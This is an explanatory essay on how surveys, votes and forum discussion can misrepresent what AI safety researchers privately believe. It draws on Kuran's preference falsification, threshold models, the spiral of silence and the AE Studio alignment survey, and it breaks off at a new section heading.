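# How well votes, surveys and public debate reveal what AI safety researchers believe

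## What researchers believe, what they say, and who counts as a safety researcher

AI safety research is work on preventing harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of it is technical, such as finding out why AI systems act against their makers' intentions, and some concerns the rules that companies and governments should follow. The field is young, and its members disagree about alignment strategy, meaning what people should do to make advanced AI safe, such as which research to fund or whether to slow development. Philanthropic funders, AI companies and governments would like to know how researchers' views are divided, but they must infer this from what researchers say in public, which letters they sign, which forum posts they upvote and how they answer surveys.

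Surveys of different groups can give very different results. In February 2026, before an invitation-only summit for leading figures in the field, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a median of 5% on a similar question, from an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals.

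The two medians describe different groups of people, so they do not contradict each other. Most of the summit's attendees had already decided that the risk was worth devoting their careers to, so their answers could show what one influential circle thinks. The AI authors mostly work on something else. In its *FAQ* on the survey's method, AI Impacts, the research group that ran it, gives a rough upper limit on the share of safety specialists. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Neither survey specifically sampled safety researchers, meaning people whose main work is reducing harm from advanced AI. The surveys also differed in date and in the period they asked about, so the difference in respondents may not explain the whole gap.

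In a mid-2024 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% named existential risk (extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) as the thing that worried them most (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). But a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation.

### Five steps from a belief to a published figure

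A view passes through five steps before it turns up in a percentage, and a different error can enter at each.

1. A person holds a view. A private belief is what someone would say if no one could link the answer to them and nothing depended on it. The error here is instability. Many people have no settled probability of catastrophe and make one up when a question calls for it, or they carry around a number they heard from a colleague.

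2. The person decides whether to express it. The error is misreporting. The economist Timur Kuran's term preference falsification means stating a view one does not hold because of expected social or professional consequences; keeping quiet is the milder form. The pressure can run either way. An employee of an AI company may play down alarm, and a newcomer who hopes for a job among alarmed people may play it up.

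3. A survey or vote includes the person, or it does not. The error is selection. Survey teams draw respondents from a list, the sampling frame, and O’Donovan and colleagues found no ready list of AI researchers, so they built one from the authors of 43,325 papers. Even with a good list there is nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who do not answer differ in their views from those who do. At events and on forums, participants select themselves. The median member of a Harvard audience, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), chose the 40–60% band on a question adapted from the one that drew 5% from AI authors, though the date and the answer format differed too.

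4. Someone records the answer under a particular wording or category. The error is mismeasurement. When O’Donovan and colleagues sorted their free-text answers, they kept existential risk (3%) apart from "alignment and control" (4%). Had they merged the two, the headline could have been as high as 7%.

5. Someone combines the answers. The error is misleading aggregation. The 1,321 AI authors who received one version of the extinction question gave a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority with very high answers pulls the mean up. Forum software aggregates as well. Karma is the weighted sum of votes on a post or comment, and also a user's accumulated total of such votes. Some forums add an agreement vote, with which readers show whether they agree with a comment as opposed to whether they value it.

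The second step also depends on second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe, because people consider others' views before they speak. In the preprint of the AI authors' survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report asking 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task. Of these, 44% said "not much," 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot. The respondents' forecasts ranged over many decades, so it is far from clear that the 44% were right.

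A group is in a state of pluralistic ignorance when most of its members are wrong about what most other members believe. This can result from a spiral of silence, in which people who think they are in the minority speak less, which makes the minority look even smaller. Pluralistic ignorance often ends when members' actual beliefs become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. One public letter can create common knowledge where a hundred private conversations might not. An opinion cascade can follow, in which what people say changes rapidly because each person who speaks makes it easier for the next.

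### The average, the spread and the truth

A funder who asks what researchers think may want to know the average view, how views vary and cluster, or whether a view is correct. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI authors which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. "Much slower" drew 5% of answers, "somewhat slower" 30%, the current speed 27%, "somewhat faster" 23% and "much faster" 16%. Scored from −2 to +2, the answers average about +0.15, which is close to the current speed, but only about a quarter of respondents chose that speed, while 35% wanted slower progress and 39% faster. A funder deciding whether to pay for work on slowing AI down would learn almost nothing from the average. If the people who want slower progress also favour the same research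 agendas, the field has camps, and the funder can ask what each camp would do with the money. Otherwise, the funder has to look at how opinion divides on each question separately.

It is harder to tell whether researchers' beliefs are correct. Grace and colleagues caution that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth. For example, their respondents' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. The two questions can be read as describing different events, but if they describe roughly the same one, at least one of the forecasts is wrong by decades.

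Agreement is good evidence when people reach it separately. Suppose that on some yes-or-no question each researcher has a 60% chance of being right, and that the two answers look equally likely beforehand. If ten researchers come to the same answer independently, the odds that they are right are 1.5 multiplied by itself ten times, about 58 to 1. If nine of them took the answer from the tenth, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the other nine add nothing. A similar rule covers numerical estimates. When the errors of *n* people have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

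*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people. For a thousand people and a correlation of just 0.1, that comes to about ten.

A newcomer who adopts the judgement of someone with ten years on the problem will probably do better than one who starts from nothing, but this deference means that counting researchers' opinions overstates the evidence. Self-selection has a similar effect. People who think catastrophe unlikely seldom take jobs preventing it, so some of the agreement among safety researchers that the risk is large predates their research. Outsiders aren't neutral either. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone assessing a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. This applies to AI companies and to safety organisations that depend on grants.

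### Who is in the field

In September 2025 the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work such as policy, governance and advocacy. These rough numbers come from adding up estimated staff at 115 organisations. They leave out technical researchers at universities who never use the label "safety", and they include few Chinese groups. The count is also too high in places. It includes 25 people at one Cambridge centre, of whom perhaps a quarter work on advanced AI.

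The count's company figures look low. It gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic alone. Even so, Arb Research puts safety staff below 5% of the workforce at each of five large AI companies. Outside the companies, the biggest employers include the UK's AI Security Institute, with about 75 people in technical and governance work, and the European Commission's AI Office, with about 50. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has about 30.

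The number of safety researchers depends on who counts as one. Arb Research counts only technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects, which excludes policy and misuse. But it includes the teams that adjust commercial models after their initial training so that they behave as intended, and estimates that more than 500 people do this "in some sense". Whether to call them safety researchers or product engineers is a judgment call, and including them could nearly double the number of technical safety researchers. The field's growth makes counting harder still, because training fellowships were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and how many of them will stay is uncertain.

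Funding is more concentrated than employment. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $409 million in 2025, roughly 70% of the list's total. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million. For 2026, Manifund expects about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, but it warns that many of its figures are best guesses and some overlap. Funders that look separate may also share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million in grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

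Much of the field's debate takes place on three public websites: LessWrong, the more specialised Alignment Forum, and the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible. These sites have ties to the field's funding. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, launched the funding scheme Lightcone Commons in July 2026, and it is expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round.

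### Why a small field is hard to poll

Keeping survey answers anonymous is harder among a thousand safety researchers than among a thousand voters in a country of 50 million. More than half of the 70 technical organisations in the 2025 count have five staff or fewer, so in many cases an employer and a research area are enough to identify a respondent. Researchers also meet the same colleagues at the same events, and someone who reads a respondent's answers today may review their grant application next year. Respondents know this, and it may affect what they say even when an interviewer promises confidentiality in good faith.

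Chance error matters less here than in a national poll, where it is the main worry. If 300 of 1,100 researchers answered and were a random draw, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The larger problem is that the 800 who did not answer are unlikely to be missing at random.

One person's misstated opinion also matters more in AI safety than in a poll of voters, where it changes little. Twelve part-time recommenders advised on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million, about $5 million each, so one who misstates an opinion may decide whether a research group exists next year.

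Funders who misread the field can back the wrong work, and a laboratory can mistake its staff's silence for agreement with its safety plan. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. AI Impacts argues that every AI policy already relies on somebody's guess about the future, so the rough guesses of many informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. But which guesses reach policymakers is still an open question. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their 3% figure that policymakers should turn from speculative future dangers to harms that already concern the public. Grace and colleagues conclude from their survey that concern about existential risk is widespread among AI researchers, 70% of whom wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Most of the people in each survey do not work on safety.

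## How people come to state views they do not hold

Timur Kuran developed his theory of preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including their leaders. Kuran recounts in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy ended. Ayatollah Khomeini, who took power next, had told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that many Iranians who wanted change had kept quiet or professed loyalty, so nobody could see how many of them there were.

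The theory requires only that people face some penalty for stating certain views and that the penalty shrinks as more people state them. It could therefore apply to AI safety, even though the field has no secret police.

### The three parts of the choice

In the book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran divides what a person gets from a public statement into three parts. For someone who privately favours *x* and is deciding which view *y* to state, the total is

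*V*(*y*) = *I*(*y*) + *R*(*y*) + *E*(*y*, *x*)

*I* is intrinsic utility, the value to the person of the group's decision. It depends on the person's statement, *y*, only to the extent that the statement changes the decision. *R* is reputational utility, which comes from how other people treat someone who has said *y*. *E* is expressive utility, the satisfaction of saying what one thinks. It is highest when *y* equals the person's actual view, *x*, and drops as the two move apart. A person falsifies a preference when reputational utility makes some *y* other than *x* the best choice.

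Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, gives an example on a scale from 0 to 100. A person wants 30, but their society rewards people for saying 70. They will say 30 if they care little about their reputation, and 70 if they care little about speaking truthfully and cannot affect the outcome. Most people will choose a number in between. The rewarded answer can also be lower than the one a person privately prefers.

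The 1989 model leaves out *I*, because one citizen among millions has almost no effect on who governs. It also has just two camps, the government at 0 and the opposition at 1, and a camp's supporters gain more from belonging to it as it grows. Kuran leaves the exact shape of these rewards open, but straight lines make the result easy to see. Let *S* be the share of people the person expects to side with the opposition, *a* the importance of reputation and *b* the importance of integrity. Siding with the opposition is the better choice when

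*aS* + *bx* > *a*(1 − *S*) + *b*(1 − *x*)

If reputation and integrity matter equally, this simplifies to *S* > 1 − *x*. A person at 0.8, who strongly favours change, will say so if they expect more than 20% of others to. If reputation matters twice as much as integrity, the same person needs to expect more than 35%, and even someone at 1, who wants complete change, needs to expect more than 25%. A group can therefore contain many convinced dissenters who all stay silent. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population wants complete change, yet public support for the government is unanimous.

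### Ten people and one threshold

The point at which a person switches is their threshold, an idea Kuran took from earlier work. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined it as the share of a group that someone must see act before joining in, and credited Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation as the source. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with riot thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by a second person with a threshold of 2, someone still breaks the window but nobody joins in. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the crowds differ only in that one person's threshold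 is slightly higher.

The general rule is short. If *F*(*r*) is the share of people whose threshold is *r* or lower, and *r*(*t*) is the share taking part at time *t*, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

Participation stops changing when it reaches a level at which *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), about the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, applies the same logic to political dissent. In its example, each of ten people has a threshold, the share of the group that must already be protesting before they join. If the thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%, only one person protests. If one of the 20s drops to 10 and the rest stay the same, nine people end up protesting.

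| Share already speaking | Original thresholds | One 20 lowered to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The person at 0 speaks | The person at 0 speaks |
| 10% | Nobody else has a threshold of 10 or less, so dissent stops | The person at 10 joins |
| 20% | | The person at 20 joins |
| 30% | | The person at 30 joins |
| 40% | | The person at 40 joins |
| 50% | | The person at 50 joins |
| 60% | | The person at 60 joins |
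| 70% | | The person at 70 joins |
| 80% | | The person at 80 joins |
| 90% | | The last person would need 100%, so dissent stops |

Public dissent rises from 10% to 90%, while the average threshold falls only from 47 to 46. A large private change can also have no public effect. If everyone in the original ten with a threshold from 30 to 80 drops to 20 instead, the average falls from 47 to 26, but dissent stays at 10% because still nobody is willing to speak second.

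Public opinion can be a poor guide to private opinion and to how public opinion itself will change. Kuran proposed measuring the fragility of an apparent consensus by taking the size of the shift that has become possible and subtracting the rise in expectations needed to trigger it. In one of his examples, public opposition could settle at 80%, but only if people first came to expect opposition above 50%, so the measure is 0.3. In another, it could reach 100% once people expected more than 20%, so the measure is 0.8. Public opposition is zero in both examples, so an outsider who counted public statements could not tell the two societies apart.

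People's later accounts of what they believed can also mislead, because after a revolution they have reasons to exaggerate how early they turned against the old order. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports hearing from several people that they had never liked diversity programmes and "couldn't say so until now". Some were presumably telling the truth, but others may have been adjusting to new pressures. The same doubt applies to later accounts of any sudden change in what a field says, including the calls for a slowdown that AI company leaders made in September 2026.

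### What changes in a small field

Kuran built the 1989 model for whole countries, and some of its assumptions fail in a field of about 1,100 people. One is that a single statement cannot affect the outcome. Rasmusen points out that people in small groups know their speeches and votes may be decisive, which gives them a reason to exaggerate or hide how extreme their views are. Suppose five advisers score a research agenda from 0 to 100 and a funder averages the scores. One adviser thinks it deserves 30 and expects the other four to say 50. Answering honestly would produce an average of 46, but answering 0 would bring it down to 40, closer to what the adviser wants. Among a thousand advisers, the same exaggeration would move the average by only 0.03, so hardly anyone would bother.

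Anonymity protects a respondent's reputation, but in a small field, a respondent who expects the published figure to sway a government still has a reason to give an answer that differs somewhat from their private belief.

In Kuran's model, reputation depends on the size of each camp, but a junior safety researcher may care mainly about the opinions of a supervisor, a likely next employer and whoever reviews the next grant application. A letter signed by a thousand strangers might not change that researcher's threshold for stating a view, while one frank remark from the supervisor could lower it to zero. The researcher may therefore have different thresholds for different audiences, and find a view easy to state in one office but risky in another.

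A third difference is that safety researchers can learn more about their field's views through private conversation than citizens of a dictatorship can learn about their nation's. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, notes that Kuran and the political scientist Susanne Lohmann both stressed how little information people in an authoritarian state have. In Kuran's account, a typical citizen knows the real views of relatives and close friends, and cannot infer from them what the nation thinks. A safety researcher who has talked frankly with 50 colleagues knows the views of almost 5% of the field. If those 50 were a random sample and the field were evenly split, the researcher's estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. But people confide in those who seem likely to agree, so the sample is not random. The conversations can also discourage dissent,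 because a doubter who gains confidence from meeting another doubter may decide to keep quiet after meeting three contented colleagues. Still, opinion should be harder to keep hidden among safety researchers than in a dictatorship, unless the people who confide in one another form separate circles.

Group size affects how predictable a shift is. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups in which people occasionally acted out of line with their thresholds, about 3% of the time on average. The average threshold was a quarter of the group. Everyone joined within ten rounds in groups of 1,000, and within about 25 in groups of 100. In groups of ten, the results still varied widely after 100 rounds, because a small group is more likely to have a large gap in its thresholds and less likely to have someone join early and bridge it.

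The AI safety field is about as big as the largest simulated groups, but many of its organisations are tiny. If the simulation is a fair guide, a change of mood could be fairly predictable across the field but depend on chance within any one organisation. However, the simulated people could all see what everyone else was doing, and researchers often cannot.

### Could the theory be wrong?

The main objection to Kuran's theory is that it can account for anything. Nobody observes people's thresholds beforehand, so one can always explain a group's silence by a gap in its thresholds and the spread of dissent by the absence of a gap. Supporters concede much of this. Kuran and Romero (2019), in *The Logic of Revolutions*, say that revolutions are typically unforeseeable because key influences on the decision to join a protest are unobservable. *Now out of Never* predicts that revolutions will continue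 to surprise the world. Kuran later argued that a theory that accurately forecast revolutions, including their timing, would refute this claim. But that would test only whether revolutions are unpredictable, which many other theories also imply, and not whether hidden preferences are the reason.

*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports computer experiments meant to test Kuran's account of why such cascades are possible but rare. Simulations like these can show that the mechanism is coherent, but they provide no evidence about what real people privately think.

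Researchers can test the theory without knowing anyone's threshold. If people misstate their views out of fear for their reputations, they should answer differently when nobody can trace the answer to them. The gap between anonymous and named answers should also shrink when people learn that their view is more popular than they thought. The basic test is to ask a random half of a group a question anonymously, ask the other half the same question by name, and compare the results.

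Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin tested both predictions in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, they recruited people in strongly Republican states and offered to make a small donation on each person's behalf to an anti-immigration organisation. They promised some participants anonymity and told others that a researcher might contact them personally about their answers. In the anonymous group 54% authorised the donation, compared with 34% in the other group. The researchers told other participants beforehand that Donald Trump was certain to win their state, and among them the gap almost disappeared. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because participants were assigned messages at random and the only threat was a possible call from a stranger.

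The gap between what people say and what they believe is sometimes small. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and colleagues asked Russians in early 2015 how many politicians on a list they supported, without asking which ones. Vladimir Putin was on the list for some respondents, chosen at random, and not for the others. The difference between the two groups' average counts gave an estimate of his support without requiring anyone to reveal whether they supported him. The estimate was about 80%, within ten percentage points of what Russians said when asked directly. This suggests that most of his support was real, although many observers had suspected that fear was inflating his ratings. It is also a reason to be cautious about assuming that a public consensus hides widespread private disagreement.

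In a third experiment, Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019) told some Hong Kong students, the day before a protest, how many of their fellow students planned to go. Those who had expected fewer became less likely to attend, which is the opposite of what the threshold model implies. In terms of Kuran's three parts, having others speak too makes speaking safer but can also make it less useful. The students may have felt that they were no longer needed, and a researcher who sees a thousand names on an open letter may feel the same about signing.

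The basic test would be feasible among safety researchers, but it would detect only large differences. If 300 answered, half by name and half anonymously, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 11 percentage points. A difference as large as the one in the donation experiment would be clear, but the smaller one found in Russia could be due to chance. Some techniques protect respondents better, such as randomised response, which adds chance to each answer, but they need even larger samples.

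### Tact, strategy, doubt and changes of mind

Kuran's term "preference falsification" covers only departures from what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures", a phrase that Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes from his book. A difference between what someone says and what an observer thinks they believe is therefore not always falsification. Suppose a researcher privately thinks that her laboratory's safety plan will probably fail. If she tells a staff meeting that she expects it to work, because doubters do not get promoted, she is falsifying. If she says nothing, she hides her view but adds no false support for the plan. A manager who counts silence as assent will wrongly conclude in both cases that she expects the plan to work.

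Suppose a researcher thinks a safety plan has a 20% chance of working, but tells its author that it "still has some open problems". This is tact if the author understands what she means. One way to distinguish tact from falsification is to ask her for a probability. A tactful researcher will say 20%, perhaps with an apology, while one who is falsifying her view will say 60%. Answers to survey questions that ask for a probability are therefore harder to soften than answers to questions that offer "somewhat concerned" as an option.

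Strategic emphasis is harder to separate from preference falsification. A researcher briefing a minister may talk about AI-assisted cyberattacks and leave out extinction because she thinks the minister will act on the first and dismiss the second. She believes everything she says, but anyone who infers her priorities from the briefing will get them wrong. She might go further and say a risk is 50% when she privately puts it at 20%, in order to get a law passed. This falls outside Kuran's definition because her motive is the outcome rather than her reputation, but it distorts a published average just as much.

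People also change their minds, often because of what others say. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people matched the lengths of lines after hearing the experimenter's accomplices all give an obviously wrong answer. Rasmusen puts the rate of imitation at 32%. Some of those who went along may have wanted to avoid standing out, and others may have begun to doubt what they saw. Rasmusen compares the second motive to diners at a Korean restaurant letting one of their party order because they trust that person's judgement. A researcher who adopts a respected colleague's estimate for this reason is sincere and will give the same answer anonymously. Asking anonymously can therefore separate the two motives, as long as the change of mind is complete.

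Over time, a view that some people only pretend to hold can become one that others sincerely hold. In his 1995 book, Kuran argues that people who feign a view must also give reasons for it and hide their objections. Newcomers hear only the reasons and are persuaded. An anonymous survey of those newcomers would find no gap between their public and private views, even if their teachers had never believed what they taught. AI safety takes in newcomers so fast that this could happen within a few years.

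Finally, some people have no settled view. If their answers are random, they will roughly cancel out when a survey compares its named and anonymous halves, whereas people who falsify their views push the named answers in one direction. But unsure people may also pick whichever number sounds respectable, and do so more when their names are attached. The survey would then show a gap between the halves, but the anonymous answers still wouldn't reveal what these people believe, because they hadn't made up their minds.

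## Why people who feel outnumbered stay silent, and how well researchers know each other's views

In Kuran's model, people decide whether to speak partly by estimating how many others will. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) that people judge how popular a view is by how often they hear it, so anyone who keeps quiet makes their own side look smaller to others.

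The idea grew out of the West German election of 1965. For months, Noelle-Neumann's polls showed the two main parties level in voting intentions, while a growing share of voters expected the Christian Democrats to win. Many voters swung to the Christian Democrats at the last minute, and the party won by about eight percentage points. Noelle-Neumann came to suspect that one side's supporters had been more willing to show their views in public, and that other voters had drawn conclusions from this.

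In Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence theory, people watch the media and those around them for signs of which opinions are gaining ground. Most people fear isolation, so they speak less when they think their side is losing and more when they think it is winning. The side that seems to be winning then appears larger than it is, so more people on the other side conclude that they are outnumbered and go quiet too. Unlike preference falsification, this process doesn't require anyone to say anything false.

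The theory applies only to controversial, morally loaded issues, because without those qualities there is no social pressure to fear, as Zerback and Fawzi explain in *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence?* (2017). Whether to halt AI development easily meets that condition, and so does whether a safety researcher should work for a company that builds frontier AI. A dispute over which statistical method best explains a model's inner workings probably doesn't, so researchers' public statements may be a better guide to their technical opinions than to their views on strategy.

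Noelle-Neumann also took a broad view of silence, counting people with firm convictions as silent if they left a campaign badge at home. By that standard, a researcher who agrees with an open letter but does not sign it is silent too.

### How strong the effect is

Most studies ask people for their opinion, how many others they think share it, and whether they would voice it in an imagined situation, such as a long train journey with a talkative stranger. *Perceived Support for One's Opinions and Willingness to Speak Out* (Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan, 1997) combined 17 of these studies. The average correlation between feeling supported and being willing to speak was about 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

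Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018), in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited*, combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.10 between how much support people perceived for their opinion and whether they expressed it. The effect was no weaker online than offline. It was largest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues they had experienced directly.

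A correlation is easier to picture as a pair of rates. Suppose that half of all people speak about an issue, and that half feel supported and half feel outnumbered. With a correlation of *r*, the share who speak is then (1 + *r*)/2 among those who feel supported and (1 − *r*)/2 among those who feel outnumbered. If *r* is 0.10, 55% of those who feel supported speak, compared with 45% of those who feel outnumbered.

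With these rates one can also work out when silence could keep a false impression alive. Imagine that a camp with a true share *p* of the group passes for the majority, and that people judge the camps only by how many members of each they hear. The camp will go on sounding larger as long as

*p*(1 + *r*)/2 > (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)/2

which simplifies to *p* > (1 − *r*)/2.

| Correlation | Speaking rate, feel supported | Speaking rate, feel outnumbered | A minority can keep passing for the majority if its share is above |
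|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (17 studies, 1997) | 52.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.10 (66 studies, 2018) | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.34 (family, friends or neighbours, obtrusive issues) | 67% | 33% | 33% |

Suppose 40 of 100 researchers favour a plan, but all 100 believe that most do. If the correlation between feeling in the majority and speaking up is 0.10, about 22 supporters and 27 opponents speak, and the researchers discover their mistake. If it is 0.34, about 27 supporters and 20 opponents speak, so the 60 opponents go on thinking they are the minority.

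The average effect is therefore too small to support the strongest version of the theory, in which anyone who feels outnumbered falls silent. With an effect this small, silence alone is also unlikely to hide a lopsided majority in a large, loosely connected public. The effect is much weaker evidence about a close-knit profession. Most people in these studies did not depend on their listeners for a job or a grant, and advanced AI is about as obtrusive an issue as there could be for people who work on it all day. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the ‘Spiral of Silence’* (2014), which covered Americans' willingness to discuss Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, is closer to the case of colleagues. People who felt that their coworkers agreed with them were about three times as likely to say they would join a conversation about the subject at work.

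The figure of 0.34 may also be too high for safety researchers. It is the largest of several subgroup results, and the largest is usually inflated partly by chance. It was measured among family, friends and neighbours, and people may be franker with colleagues whose job is to find flaws in arguments. The calculation also assumes that people judge others' opinions only by who speaks, but researchers also see surveys and votes and talk in private.

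Critics of this literature mostly complain that its tests are too weak. *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism* (Thurre, Gale and Staerklé, 2019) cites a review that found that 28 of 32 studies had ignored the timing of their test or got it wrong. A survey taken before opinion begins to shift can miss a spiral of silence. Thurre and colleagues also object that many studies measured hypothetical willingness to speak, when other people can react only to what someone actually says or does. But a correlation between feeling supported and speaking up can also overstate the effect. Outspoken people find out who their allies are, and many people assume that others think as they do, so feeling supported may be a result of speaking rather than a cause.

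Experiments avoid this problem. Zerback and Fawzi showed 364 Germans a video of a young immigrant bullying a German child. Most of them then read a Facebook discussion about whether to expel violent immigrants, with either two or ten comments that were all in favour, all against or evenly split. Even these few comments considerably changed participants' estimates of how many people supported expulsion. Supporters of expulsion who read opposing comments became less willing to speak, online and offline. A few prolific writers on a forum could similarly shape what AI safety researchers think their colleagues believe.

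The same study distinguishes "speaking out", which means taking a stand, from "speaking up", which means joining a discussion without revealing one's position. A researcher who posts ten comments on the details of a laboratory's safety plan, but never mentions that the plan seems hopeless, has spoken up without speaking out. Counting active participants would not show whether they had shared their positions.

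There is less evidence that silence spirals, because showing this takes repeated measurements. *Observing the “spiral” in the spiral of silence* (Matthes, 2015) surveyed the same people about unemployment three times. It compared changes in how they saw the climate of opinion with changes in how much they expressed their own views, and the results supported the theory. No comparable study has followed safety researchers.

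### When most people are wrong about most people

One of the best-measured cases of pluralistic ignorance comes from Saudi Arabia, where custom usually gave a husband the final say on whether his wife took a job. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott gathered 500 young married men in Riyadh in groups of about 30, each group from one part of the city. The men stated privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room had said yes. The most accurate guesser won a prize.

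About 87% of the men said yes, but the average guess was 63%. The economists then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session and offered everyone a choice between a small gift card and signing their wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who weren't. Four months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

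Each man guessed the views of the people in the room with him, all of whom had answered the question. The measured error was therefore real, and couldn't have come from comparing guesses about one group with answers from another. Because the men were randomly assigned, the study also shows that correcting the error changed what some of them did.

People who learn that others are on their side can also become less likely to act, as the Hong Kong students did in Cantoni and colleagues' experiment. This may be because a protester can leave the common effort to others, whereas a man deciding whether to sign up his wife mainly needs to know that his neighbours will not think less of him. A researcher deciding whether to admit doubts about a popular research agenda could be in either position.

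### What alignment researchers thought their colleagues believed

In April 2024, the software company AE Studio asked alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, about their own views and those of their community. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that the company recruited about 125 researchers, almost entirely by posting a form on LessWrong. AE Studio promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent and gave $3,720, which implies that 93 people qualified. Most respondents were under 30, about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

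Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They first rated statements about their own views, such as "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment", and later rated matching statements that began "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes". Berg and colleagues then compared the two sets of answers. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and capabilities research means work that makes AI more powerful.

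| Topic | Respondents' own views | Their prediction of the community's view |
|---|---|---|
| Most promising research | Testing models and studying their inner workings came first, theory last | Much the same order |
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most of the community expects it |
| Capabilities and alignment research | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Whether the field should draw on more disciplines | More than 55% agreed | Lukewarm |
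| Value of high intelligence in a researcher | One quality among several | About 2.5 times as important as respondents themselves thought |

Respondents were also more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI arrived than they thought their colleagues were. On AGI, capabilities research and the chances of progress, they thought the community was more alarmed or stricter than respondents actually were. Outsiders often suspect the opposite, that safety researchers are privately more worried than they let on.

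Researchers were right about their colleagues' views on research directions but wrong about when their colleagues expected AGI to arrive. A plausible reason is that views on research directions are easier to observe. Anyone in the field can see which papers appear, which teams are hiring and what funders pay for. A researcher's forecast is visible only if the researcher publishes it, and someone who expects AGI in three years has a stronger reason to write about it than someone who expects it in fifteen. Colleagues would then overestimate how many researchers expect AGI soon, even if nobody was afraid to disagree.

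Respondents may also have looked mistaken because of who answered the survey. They were predicting the views of the whole community, but AE Studio checked their predictions against the views of people who answered a form on one website. If 55% of the field expected AGI within five years but only 40% of respondents did, a respondent who correctly predicted 55% would look mistaken. This could easily have happened if busy senior staff at AI companies expected AGI sooner and ignored the form. At least one person at OpenAI and one at Anthropic responded, but that doesn't show the survey represented either company well.

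The scale is also a problem because someone who thinks the community is evenly divided has to give a single answer. They may choose the middle option, the one they hear most often, or the one they associate with the field's leaders. The wording "The community as a whole believes" particularly encourages the last of these. A respondent can know that many colleagues expect AGI later and still regard the short forecast as the community's position.

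AE Studio also had a stake in the findings. Berg and colleagues say openly that the company wants to pursue neglected approaches to alignment, and one of their main results is that respondents did not think existing research was on track. They published the anonymised data, so others can check the calculations, but this doesn't fix the problems with the sample. The forecasts are out of date because AI has advanced so much since April 2024. The gap between what respondents believed and what they thought the others believed is the more lasting result, and researchers need to test it again with a better sample.

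### Philosophers do not know their field either

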